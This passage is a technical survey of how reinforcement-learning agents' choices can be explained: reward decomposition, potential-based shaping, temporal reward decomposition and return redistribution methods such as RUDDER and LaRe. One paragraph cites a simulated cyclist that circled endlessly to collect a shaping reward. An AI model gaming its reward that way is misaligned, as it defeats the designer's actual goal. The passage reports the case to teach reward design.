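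The credits add up to the original reward, so the robot still chooses the flight. But both components are now the same function, $R/2$, the equal split that Grimm and Singh gave as an uninteresting example. Worse, the chart would show the flight scoring 0.2 higher than the rough road for punctuality, although the rough road is always on time and the flight usually isn't.

Dividing the credit is more informative when the conditions have different roles. Suppose the parcel has to arrive on time and the robot must bring back a signature or a photo. When all three conditions hold, punctuality gets 2/3 of a point and the other two get 1/6 each. These shares correctly show that punctuality was harder to do without. But the credit for the signature depends on whether the parcel was on time and whether there was a photo, so it isn't a reward for the signature alone.

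Another repair is to add a term for the combination:

$$R = w_0 + w_A A + w_B B + w_{AB}\,AB$$

Any reward that depends on two yes-or-no conditions has this form. If the robot earned 0.3 for each condition and a bonus of 0.4 for both, a chart of the three terms would be useful. But in the all-or-nothing case, $w_{AB}$ is 1 and every other weight is 0, so the chart accurately shows a single bar, labelled "on time and intact", whose height is the original Q-value. The number of possible terms also grows quickly with the number of conditions, reaching 1,023 for ten conditions.

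### Replacing the reward with a readable one

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe the reward in most robotic tasks as "binary and non-decomposable", because it records only success or failure. They instead train the robot on a sum of points for properties of the objects it deals with. A simulated flying agent gets 1 point for landing on a surface within 5 degrees of level and another if the surface isn't grey. A simulated arm with a suction gripper gets 1 point for picking up a cube and 0 for a bowl, plus up to 1 point for the object's colour, with purple worth the most.

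They also changed the actions, because a motor command such as "move left" could be the start of several different plans. The agent instead picks a point in the image at which to land or grasp. It learns one map of Q-values over the image for each property, adds the maps together and chooses the point with the highest total.

In one scene, the agent picked up a blue cube instead of a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
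|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Lu and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn the values into text. It wrote that the red cube had the higher shape value but the blue cube's colour made it the better choice overall. This correctly describes the numbers. But both objects are cubes and would earn the same point for shape, so the difference in shape value must come from errors in the estimates or from what the agent expects to pick up later. A user who took that difference as a fact about the two objects would be misled.

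The explanations also apply only to an agent trained on the new reward, which adds a score for shape to a score for colour. With six colours ranked from red at 0 to purple at 1, a purple bowl earns 0 for shape and 1 for colour, and a red cube earns 1 for shape and 0 for colour. Both objects earn the same total, although Lu and colleagues count picking up a bowl as a failure. An agent trained on a pass-or-fail reward for cubes would have no reason to pick up the bowl.

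On the grasping task, the agent with separate maps made the best choice about 91% of the time, against 88% for ordinary Q-learning. Each separate map learned from one component of the new reward, while ordinary Q-learning learned from their sum. The result suggests that keeping separate Q-values didn't harm performance. Lu and colleagues didn't compare either agent with one trained on success or failure alone, which would have tested whether the new reward changed the task. They acknowledge that they assume the components are already implicit in the task.

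That assumption would be wrong for the parcel robot, but it is sometimes reasonable. If the operator of a flying robot cares separately about flat ground and distance from crowds, and more of one can make up for less of the other, then the sum of the two may describe the task better than the pass-or-fail signal did.

Designers also replace binary rewards because agents can fail to learn from them. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models to solve puzzles by generating video, and tried a reward based only on success. Over 1,000 training steps, the success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so the model has nothing to learn from if they all fail.

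### Shaping rewards that cancel out

There is a way to give an agent more frequent rewards without changing its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, for example one that rises as the robot gets closer to the door. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent gets an extra reward of

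$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are best.

For the robot at the fork, let the potential be 2 at the fork, 6 and 8 on the two squares of the upper route, and 3, 4, 6 and 8 on the four squares of the lower route. The door has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are the extra rewards after discounting:

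| Move | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.400 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 1.080 | 0.540 |
| 3 | −6.480 | 1.134 |
| 4 | | 0.875 |
| 5 | | −5.249 |
| Total | −2.000 | −2.000 |

Going up looks much better after one move, but the totals are equal. Each square's potential enters the sum twice, first as a gain when the robot arrives and then as an equal loss when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting square is left:

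$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting square is the same whichever action the robot takes, so every Q-value in that state changes by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, points out that this equation holds for every policy, not only the best one. If an agent kept a separate Q-value for the shaping reward, the correct difference in that Q-value between any two actions would therefore be zero. The shaping reward can greatly affect how fast the agent learns, but it should not appear in an explanation of why the agent preferred one action to another.

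The same result limits how far an arbitrary split can distort a chart. Moving a shaping reward of this kind from one component to another changes both components' Q-values but not the differences between actions. The 5 points for overtaking did change those differences, because the car received them for one action but not the other.

Extra rewards that don't follow the formula can change behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on each lap. An explanation that named this reward as the reason for the circling would have been correct. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for speed and distance appeared in the explanations, so either the rewards departed from the formula or the network's estimates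 were inaccurate. Leaving out the factor $\gamma$, or ending an episode in a state with a nonzero potential, stops the terms from cancelling.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the shaping reward helps learning by acting as a set of initial guesses about which states are good. Suppose one Q-learning agent receives the shaping reward and another doesn't, but starts with Q-values that are higher by the potential $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that even a perfect potential helps only if the agent's own initial Q-values suit it.

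A perfect potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Devidze and colleagues note that, with this potential, the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. If the robot at the fork gets points only for the door and falls from the stairs one time in four, it receives 0 for going down and about −0.5 for going up. The user has a dense reward, with a number for every move, but the −0.5 is just the difference between the Q-values of 6.08 and 6.56. Devidze and colleagues also consider such rewards harder to interpret than sparse ones.

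Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. So if a developer adds a new reward term to make it show up in comparisons between actions, the term may change the best policy.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

The parcel reward doesn't split, but it does express what the customer wants. Some goals can't be expressed by the standard kind of reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that even a task as simple as "always move in the same direction" has no Markov reward on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies satisfy the instruction, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

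Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If the agent visits both states whatever it does, the arithmetic is the same as for the parcel. The two acceptable policies together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, so if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

Such tasks aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward if one exists. A richer description of the state can sometimes help. For example, if the state also recorded the agent's last direction, a reward could favor repeating that direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later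 work that resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing new states.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can stand in for several objectives only if the objectives combine as a weighted sum. Suppose a robot has three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the third scores 4 for each. An owner who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose the third. But if the scores are combined using positive weights that add up to 1, one objective has a weight of at least 0.5, so the policy that scores 10 on that objective gets a total of at least 5, while the third gets 4. A single reward also cannot express strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", or the goal of maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

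They find similar limits for two other kinds of goal. The first is risk aversion, such as an owner's preference for a guaranteed 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing. No Markov reward can express the standard formulas for risk aversion across environments. There is also no general reward for "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the robot could do rather than what it does. A programmer can write a reward for one known building by listing the places the robot can't return from, but that list won't work in another building.

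These results depend on Skalse and Abate's strict requirement that the reward rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward always exists, as long as that policy always takes the same action in a given state. They prefer the strict standard because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

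A tidy set of reward components may describe a compromise the designer made in order to have a reward at all. If an owner wanted a minimum level of safety but got a robot trained on a weighted sum, a chart of the components can show how the robot trades safety for speed, but not that the owner never wanted that trade.

Specialised algorithms exist for several of these goals, including strict priorities and minimum levels. An agent trained with one of them might have a readable reason for its choice that doesn't depend on adding up reward components, such as "the faster route fell below the safety minimum".

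### What an unstructured environment withholds

An unstructured environment supplies raw observations, such as camera images, and a total reward, but no list of objects, events or sources of reward. To build reward components, someone has to name each one, provide a way to detect the events it refers to, and specify how many points each event contributes.

People have usually supplied the names of a reward's parts. Even the language model that split the water-tank reward for Kim and colleagues could use code written by people and a short description of the system. It would have much less information if it had only a camera image and a score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo and Sinha (2026) divide the reward for a language-model agent's whole attempt among subtasks from a fixed list.

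When part of the reward has a name such as "stairs", a program still has to recognise stairs in the image. Lu and colleagues could read the slope of a landing site from a simulated depth image and compare it with a threshold. For properties that a camera can't capture, they suggest adding other sensing systems, such as one that listens for a metallic sound when the robot strikes an object. Each detector makes errors. If a stairs detector misses some of the robot's encounters with the stairs, the points for those encounters end up in a remainder labelled "everything else".

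Missing point values are the easiest of these gaps to fill, provided the reward really is a sum. If the total drops by 4 whenever the robot steps beside the stairs and nothing else happens, the penalty for stepping there is 4 points. This method fails for events that always happen together, because which of them the points belong to can't be determined from the data.

When the robot gets 10 points for reaching the door and nothing for anything else, none of the reward is for the stairs. An analyst could still add a stairs component of −4 and offset it with +4 in the remainder. Compared with going down, going up would then score −4 for the stairs and +3.52 for everything else, a total of −0.48. With a stairs component of −1, the figures would be −1 and +0.52, and the total would be the same. The analyst can therefore make the stairs look as important or as trivial as they like. The stairs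 lower the robot's chance of reaching the door from 100% to 75%, but no way of dividing up the reward shows this.

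## What can be explained when the only reward comes at the end

Suppose an agent gets 1 point when it succeeds and 0 at every other step. Its reward has only one part, but its Q-value still has a definite meaning. If $p_n$ is the probability that the agent succeeds exactly $n$ steps from now, then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{n} \gamma^n p_n$$

The Q-value weights each possible success by its probability and counts it for less the later it comes. Without discounting, the Q-value is the probability of success. The textbook example in *RL value iteration* is a gambler who bets until he reaches his target of 100 or has nothing left. He gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, so the value of holding any smaller amount is his probability of reaching it from there. Most agents discount, so their Q-values combine the chance of success with the delay.

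### One number for delay and risk

Take a discount factor of 0.95 and an agent that has to choose between a slow, safe route and a fast, risky one:

| Route | Chance of success | Delay | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100% | 20 steps | $0.95^{20} \approx 0.358$ |
| Fast | 60% | 10 steps | $0.6 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.359$ |

The agent takes the fast route because its Q-value is higher by about 0.001. The two routes look interchangeable to someone who sees only the Q-values, although one of them fails 40% of the time.

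A reward difference explanation doesn't help when the reward has only one component. The chart has one bar, labelled "success", with a height of 0.001. The bar for a preferred action is always positive, so it shows only that the agent preferred this action. The minimal sufficient explanation is empty.

Converting the Q-value into a distance doesn't separate delay from risk either. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the number of steps to a goal as $\log_\gamma V$, where $V$ is the value of the state. This gives the correct 20 steps for the slow route but 19.96 for the fast route, because the formula assumes the agent always arrives.

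The discount factor determines which route the agent takes. At 0.9 the fast route has the higher expected discounted return, 0.209 to 0.122, and at 0.99 the slow route does, 0.818 to 0.543. The break-even point is just above 0.95. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes the underlying conflict between maximizing the chance of arriving and minimizing the expected number of steps. A faithful explanation of why the agent took the risk therefore has to mention the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen only to make training more stable.

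### Splitting the reward by time

A terminal reward has no named parts, but it does arrive at a particular step. Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which Towers and colleagues developed, treats each future step as a separate part. For every action, the network outputs $N+1$ numbers instead of one:

$$q^{\text{TRD}}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; \gamma^{N-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

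The first $N$ elements are the discounted rewards the agent expects at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last element is the total it expects after that. The elements add up to the Q-value for the same reason that component Q-values do, and the agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

For the drone's choice between the treasure chest and the four coins, the vectors are

$$\text{chest: } (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3.26) \qquad \text{coins: } (0,\ 0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.86,\ 0.81)$$

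The totals are the familiar 3.26 and 3.52, but the user can now see that the coins win because they come sooner.

Splitting the reward by time step avoids the arbitrariness of splitting the self-driving car's reward into progress and risk. The environment fixes when each reward arrives, so nobody can move one from step 3 to step 7. This split also doesn't require anyone to name the parts.

The network can't learn this split from the total alone, because many different vectors have the same sum. Towers and colleagues tried training it so that only the sum of the elements matched the usual Q-learning target, and it didn't learn the correct elements. They instead gave each element its own target, using the fact that a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move. The procedure takes the vector for the best action in the next state, multiplies it by $\gamma$, moves every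 element one place later and puts the reward just received at the front. The vector is now one element too long, so the procedure adds the last two elements together.

For the drone's first move towards the coins, with $N = 4$, this gives:

| | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in the next state | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Target for the current state | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

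*Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) had earlier used a similar shift to learn distances. Its network predicts the probability that a goal is 0, 1, 2 or more steps away, and each update moves those probabilities along by one place.

In the choice between the slow and fast routes, TRD separates the two quantities that the Q-value had combined. Each vector has one nonzero element, and dividing that element by its discount gives the probability of success at that step:

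| Route | Nonzero element | Discount at that step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.358, after 20 steps | 0.358 | 100% |
| Fast | 0.359, after 10 steps | 0.599 | 60% |

The single bar of 0.001 becomes two bars, +0.359 at step 10 and −0.358 at step 20. A user could see from them that the agent accepted a 40% risk of failure to finish ten steps sooner. If the arrival time varied, the probabilities would spread over several steps, and adding them up over the first $N$ steps would give the chance of succeeding within those steps.

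This calculation works only if the reward is either zero or one fixed amount. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Equal chances of winning and losing at the same step average to 0, which is also the value of a guaranteed draw. Separate vectors for wins and losses would distinguish the two cases.

### Adding the vector to a trained agent

Towers and colleagues started from agents that other developers had already trained on three Atari games. For each game they trained a new agent, the student, to output the vector. The student first learned from the original agent's stored experience and then played for another 4 million steps, while an extra training term pulled its choices towards the original agent's. These are the final scores from one training run per game, with a vector covering 25 steps:

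| Game | Original agent | Agent with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324.0 | 1444.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2433.0 | 2756.0 |

The extra outputs didn't make the agents play worse, although training ran about 10% slower. The higher scores don't show that TRD improves play, because the students also had additional training.

The student chooses an action by adding up the entries in its vector, so the vector helps produce the choice. The vector is weaker evidence about the original agent. Although the student's Q-values came close to the original's, Yau and colleagues proved that agents with identical Q-values can have different expected futures.

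In one Space Invaders scene, the student predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. Its predictions for the first two, at 6 and 15 steps, were confident, while those for the third and fourth were spread over several steps. Towers and colleagues also made a separate heat map for each future reward. In a Breakout scene, the ball had the most influence on the reward predicted for the next step, while the bricks had more influence than the ball on the reward predicted for 40 steps away. The experiments show that the method works with neural networks, but they don't test it on a terminal reward, because both games give rewards often.

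### Reporting a probability of success

Many users would rather hear "moving left has a 74% chance of reaching the table" than see a chart of discounted rewards. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to estimate that probability.

The simplest is to count. The agent remembers every action it takes during training and whether the episode ended in success:

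$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

Here $T_t$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and $T_s$ is the number of those times that were part of a successful episode. The counts include the agent's early mistakes. If an action led to failure the first 40 times and to success the next 60 times, the estimate is 60%, even if the agent now always succeeds. The memory also grows with every episode, and counting is impractical when the agent sees camera images that rarely repeat.

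A second method learns the probability alongside the Q-value:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\big[\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\big]$$

The success flag $\varphi$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. This is the update for an undiscounted Q-value with the success flag in place of the reward, so shaping rewards can't distort it. As with drSARSA, the estimate includes the effects of random exploration, in this case the failures it causes.

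The P-value does not influence the agent's choices. The correct P-value is 100% for the slow route and 60% for the fast one, yet the agent takes the fast route. A robot that explained itself by P-values alone would have to justify picking the route that is less likely to work, so the user also needs to know about the delay.

The third method calculates the probability from the Q-value, with no extra memory or training. It assumes that $Q \approx R^T\gamma^n$, where $R^T$ is the terminal reward and $n$ is the number of steps until the agent gets it. Solving for $n$ gives a distance, which the method then converts into a probability:

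$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} \qquad\qquad \hat{P}_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right)$$

The method replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The designer supplies $\sigma$, which measures how often a move goes somewhere other than intended. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm and the constants to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods.

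The formula has no general justification, because it assumes that the agent will succeed and then treats distance as a sign of risk. With $\sigma = 0$, it gives both routes a 78% chance of success, when the true figures are 100% and 60%. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Cruz and colleagues used, it would give a 0% chance of success to an agent that is certain to succeed in 44 steps.

The test of all three methods used a simulated robot that had to cross a six-room building to reach a table. The robot got 1 point for reaching the table and −1 for leaving through an exit. After 50 episodes, the counting method estimated the chance of success at 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying put. By the end of training, its estimates for the three actions were similar.

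The formula's results had a root mean squared error of less than 10 percentage points relative to the counts, which was smaller than the error of the learned P-values. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the counts include failures from earlier in training, and a more accurate method could disagree with them more. The two routes to the table were also symmetrical, and all the estimates rose together as the robot learned. A test with one long safe route and one short risky route would have shown whether the formula confuses distance with risk.

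In a second task, a robot arm had to sort six objects using camera images. Counting was impossible, so Cruz and colleagues used only the formula. It gave a 59% chance of sorting everything after grabbing an object and 38% after moving left, but they didn't compare these figures with how often the arm succeeded. Moving left with nothing in its grip delays the arm but needn't stop it from finishing, so some of the gap may be due to the delay.

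Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, applied the formula to a simulated drone searching for a mailbox. Some of the drone's Q-values were negative, and a negative number has no logarithm, so they rescaled the Q-values to put the highest one observed in each state just below the full reward. The drone's explanation could then be that moving left had a 97% chance of success and moving right 88%. But the rescaling gives the action with the highest Q-value an estimated chance of success near 100%, however poor that action is. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that the method could still produce high probabilities for an agent that failed to learn the task.

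People like these explanations. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, leaving out those who had rushed. Participants saw a robot's action with an explanation that gave either a Q-value or a probability of success, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10:

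| Participants | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 with little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 who considered themselves experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The ratings measure plausibility. Participants didn't have to predict anything or show that they understood the robot, and they had no way to notice a wrong percentage.

### The same numbers for different reasons

For the robot at the fork, a correct probability gets closer to the real reason than the Q-value did. With the terminal reward of 10 and the risk of a fall from the stairs, the vectors for the two routes are

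$$\text{up: } (0,\ 0,\ 6.08) \qquad \text{down: } (0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 6.56)$$

Dividing by the discounted reward gives going up a 75% chance of success after three moves and going down a 100% chance after five. The user learns that going up is faster but less reliable.

The explanation still leaves out the stairs. If the stairs were harmless but the upper door were locked one time in four, the vectors and probabilities would be the same. Failure brings a reward of 0, the same as an ordinary step, so the vector does not record how or when the robot fails. If there were two upper routes of equal length and risk, the numbers would also not show which one the robot planned to take. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* addresses this gap by predicting other outcomes, such as a fall, at each future step.

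The distance to a goal doesn't fully explain why an agent fails to reach it. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps where a trained policy leads from each starting point. Success was rarer for distant goals, but goals at similar distances could have very different maps. For some, most starting points led to the goal, while for others the policy also drew the agent towards other places.

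Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from its expected rewards. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. The 100 participants saw a chart and a text description of an agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps and picked its goal from the four options. They were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

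Most of that small advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The format may have been part of the problem, since participants rated this explanation the hardest to understand of the four in the study. Accuracy was higher, at 53.0%, with short videos of the agent's behaviour in similar situations. Four agents that each received a single point for achieving their goal would be even harder to tell apart, because their rewards would all have the same sign.

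### When success is far away

TRD needs one output for every future step it covers. With the 40 steps that Towers and colleagues used for their explanations, a terminal reward 300 steps away produces 40 zeros and a last element that contains the whole Q-value. The user learns only the Q-value and that the agent expects no reward in the next 40 steps. The vector becomes informative only near the end of the task, when few decisions may be left to explain.

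Grouping the steps extends the range. With groups of two steps, the drone's vectors shrink to $(0, 0, 3.26)$ for the chest and $(0.95, 1.76, 0.81)$ for the coins. Forty groups of ten steps would cover 400 steps with the same number of outputs as before. But each group's value again mixes delay and risk. At a discount factor of 0.95, a value of 0.359 for steps 10 to 19 could mean a 60% chance of success at step 10 or a 95% chance at step 19.

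A network could have more outputs. Towers and colleagues found no loss of performance as they lengthened the output vector, though they call for tests on longer vectors and harder environments. Long delays also make the discounted values very small. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is worth only 0.049 now, so an error of 0.005 in the network's output changes the estimated chance of success by about 10 percentage points.

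A learned P-value has no discount and no fixed horizon, so it can cover the whole task with one extra output per action. Together with the Q-value, it also gives an estimate of the delay:

$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{P(s,a)}$$

For the fast route, this is $\log_{0.95}(0.359/0.6)$, or 10 steps, which is correct. If the arrival time varies, the result is at most the true average delay, because earlier successes have more weight in the Q-value. Both estimates must be for the same policy, with the same amount of exploration.

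In a 300-move game, a player would then know the agent's chance of winning and roughly how long the win would take, but not which moves would lead to it. Return redistribution tries to identify those moves by learning a reward for each earlier step.

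## Learning a split of the reward from experience

An agent that plays thousands of episodes leaves a record of what it did and how each episode ended. Some methods use this record to divide the final reward among the steps of an episode, and others use it to sort rewards into kinds. Many of these methods are designed to speed up training, so good experimental results don't show that the learned split explains anything.

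### Crediting the step where the prediction changes

In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues train a network to predict an episode's return from everything the agent has seen and done so far. The network makes a new prediction after every step, and the change from the previous prediction becomes the reward for that step.

Take an agent that enters a room with a key on a table, walks down a corridor and tries to open a door. It gets 1 point if the door opens and 0 otherwise, and it can't go back for the key. Early in training it picks up the key in a third of its episodes. The lock jams one time in ten, so the average return is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.3$. With a perfect predictor, a successful episode looks like this:

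| Step | What happens | Predicted return | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the room | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Enters the corridor | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | Walks to the door | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | Turns the key | 0.9 | 0 |
| End | The door opens | | 0.1 |

The first step has no earlier prediction to compare with, so its 0.3 is just the average return and doesn't explain anything. Picking up the key raises the prediction to 0.9. The network can't predict whether the lock will jam, so a correction at the end adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction, which is 0.1 if the door opens and −0.9 if it doesn't. An agent that leaves the key behind gets 0.3 and then −0.3.

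With the correction, the credits in every episode add up to the original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues, who assume no discounting, prove that the best policies therefore stay the same. But they would also stay the same if each of the five steps in a successful episode got 0.2, so equal totals don't single out one answer. The researchers add a stricter requirement, that after any step the agent should expect no further reward. For a given policy, this fixes the expected credit at each later step as the change in the original Q-value:

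$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The credits still depend on the policy. Once the agent has learned to pick up the key every time, the prediction is 0.9 from the first step onwards, and picking up the key gets no credit, although the agent can't succeed without it. The difference in credit between picking up the key and leaving it is still 0.9, since the credits were 0.6 and −0.3 early in training and are now 0 and −0.9. But the original Q-values also differ by 0.9, so a user who asks why the agent picked up the key gets the same number as before. The split adds only a timeline of when the agent's prospects changed during an episode.

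A real predictor makes mistakes, and each mistake turns into credit. If its prediction drifts from 0.88 to 0.93 in the corridor, walking receives a meaningless credit of 0.05. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM, a network with a memory, because its predictions tend to stay constant until something worth storing happens. They also give it the changes between consecutive steps. The agent still holds the key at the door, so a network that saw only whole observations could predict the likely outcome from the last few and overlook the moment when the agent picked up the key. They still list misleading credits and very long episodes among the method's limitations.

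The RUDDER experiments measure learning. In one grid task, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50. RUDDER solved the task far faster than versions of Q-learning and potential-based shaping. On 52 Atari games, it beat the baseline's final score in 29 and fell short in 23. In an illustration from Bowling, with the score given only at the end of the episode, the credit goes to the actions that steer the ball into the pins, as a viewer would hope. The Atari scores are averages over three training runs, but they don't show whether separate runs credit the same moves.

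### Credits that only have to add up

A simpler approach learns a reward $\hat{R}(s,a)$ for single steps and adjusts it until the sum over an episode matches the return. This assumes that the return can be written as such a sum. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the distance a robot has run and the number of products made as examples of returns that can, in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. The assumption fails if the door needs two keys and the agent drops each one into a bag that its camera can't see into. The second key is worth something only if the agent already has the first, so the arithmetic is the same as for the parcel that had to arrive on time and intact.

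Even when a sum exists, the data may not determine it, because each episode provides one return and many unknown step rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed". Their method, randomized return decomposition, draws $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, scales up their rewards and compares the result with the return $R_{\text{ep}}$. Training minimises the average of

$$\Big(R_{\text{ep}} - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \hat{R}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

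where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of sampled steps. Sampling makes long episodes affordable, but it also affects which split the training prefers. Suppose the key-and-door agent succeeds and the method samples one step. If the key has all the credit, the scaled-up guess is 5 when the method happens to draw that step and 0 otherwise, and the average squared error is 4. If all five steps have 0.2, every guess is exactly 1 and the error is 0. Both splits add up to 1, and the training favours the one that contains no information about the key. With four sampled steps, the penalty for crediting only the key shrinks to 0.25, and with all five it disappears.

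With $K = 1$, the best solution gives each step the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by the length of the episode. For the agent that takes the key a third of the time, entering the room gets 0.06, and each of the four steps with the key gets 0.18. Carrying the key down the corridor looks as important as picking it up. The credits in an episode with the key add up to 0.78, although these episodes return 0.9 on average.

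Ren and colleagues found that the preference for smooth credits was crucial to how well their agents learned. Small, evenly spread rewards give an agent feedback at every step, but a person trying to find the decisive moment would want the credit concentrated there.

### Named measures from a language model

These credits have no names, so a user can see that step 2 mattered but has to watch the episode to find out what happened there. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier causal variant that removes the parts of the observation that don't affect the reward, but they point out that the remaining features still have no readable meaning.

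Their own method, LaRe, gets its names from a language model. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and of every number in the agent's observation. It proposes several ways to measure performance, combines them into an improved version and writes a program that calculates the measures at each step. A second network turns the measures into a reward, and training adjusts this network until the rewards in an episode add up to its return:

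$$\Big(R_{\text{ep}} - \sum_t f\big(\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the language model's program and $f$ is the network. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, the measures covered height, safe control and stability.

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on tasks that already had a reward at every step, which they hid from the agent and replaced with the total at the end. They could therefore check how closely each measure followed the hidden reward. These are the average correlations:

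| Task | Numbers in the observation | LaRe's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents spreading out to targets | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Six agents, predators and prey | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Running robot | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.20 | 0.49 |

LaRe used about five measures per task, while the humanoid's observation contains 376 numbers. A few named measures that follow the reward this closely are a much better starting point for an explanation than the raw observation, though they follow it only weakly for the predators and prey (0.12).

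But the names belong to the inputs of $f$, and the network combines these into one number, so nobody can read off how many points the humanoid got for stability. One of the simplified versions that Qu and colleagues tested would allow this, because it gives each measure a plus or minus sign and adds them up. An agent trained with it still did better than one trained on the final return alone. They used this version to check that the measures carry information about the reward and did not try it as an explanation.

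The hidden reward for the humanoid had no term for stability, but LaRe added a measure of it. On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe matched or outperformed agents that received the true reward at every step, and Qu and colleagues credit such additional measures. The added measure complicates an explanation of the agent's behavior, because the agent may keep its balance for a reason absent from the original reward.

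The names can also be wrong. Before LaRe's automatic check, 0% to 40% of the generated programs ran, depending on the task; afterwards, all of them did. The check only tests whether a program runs, so a measure labelled "stability" could still calculate something else. LaRe also needs documented observations, and Qu and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

### Finding the steps that mattered

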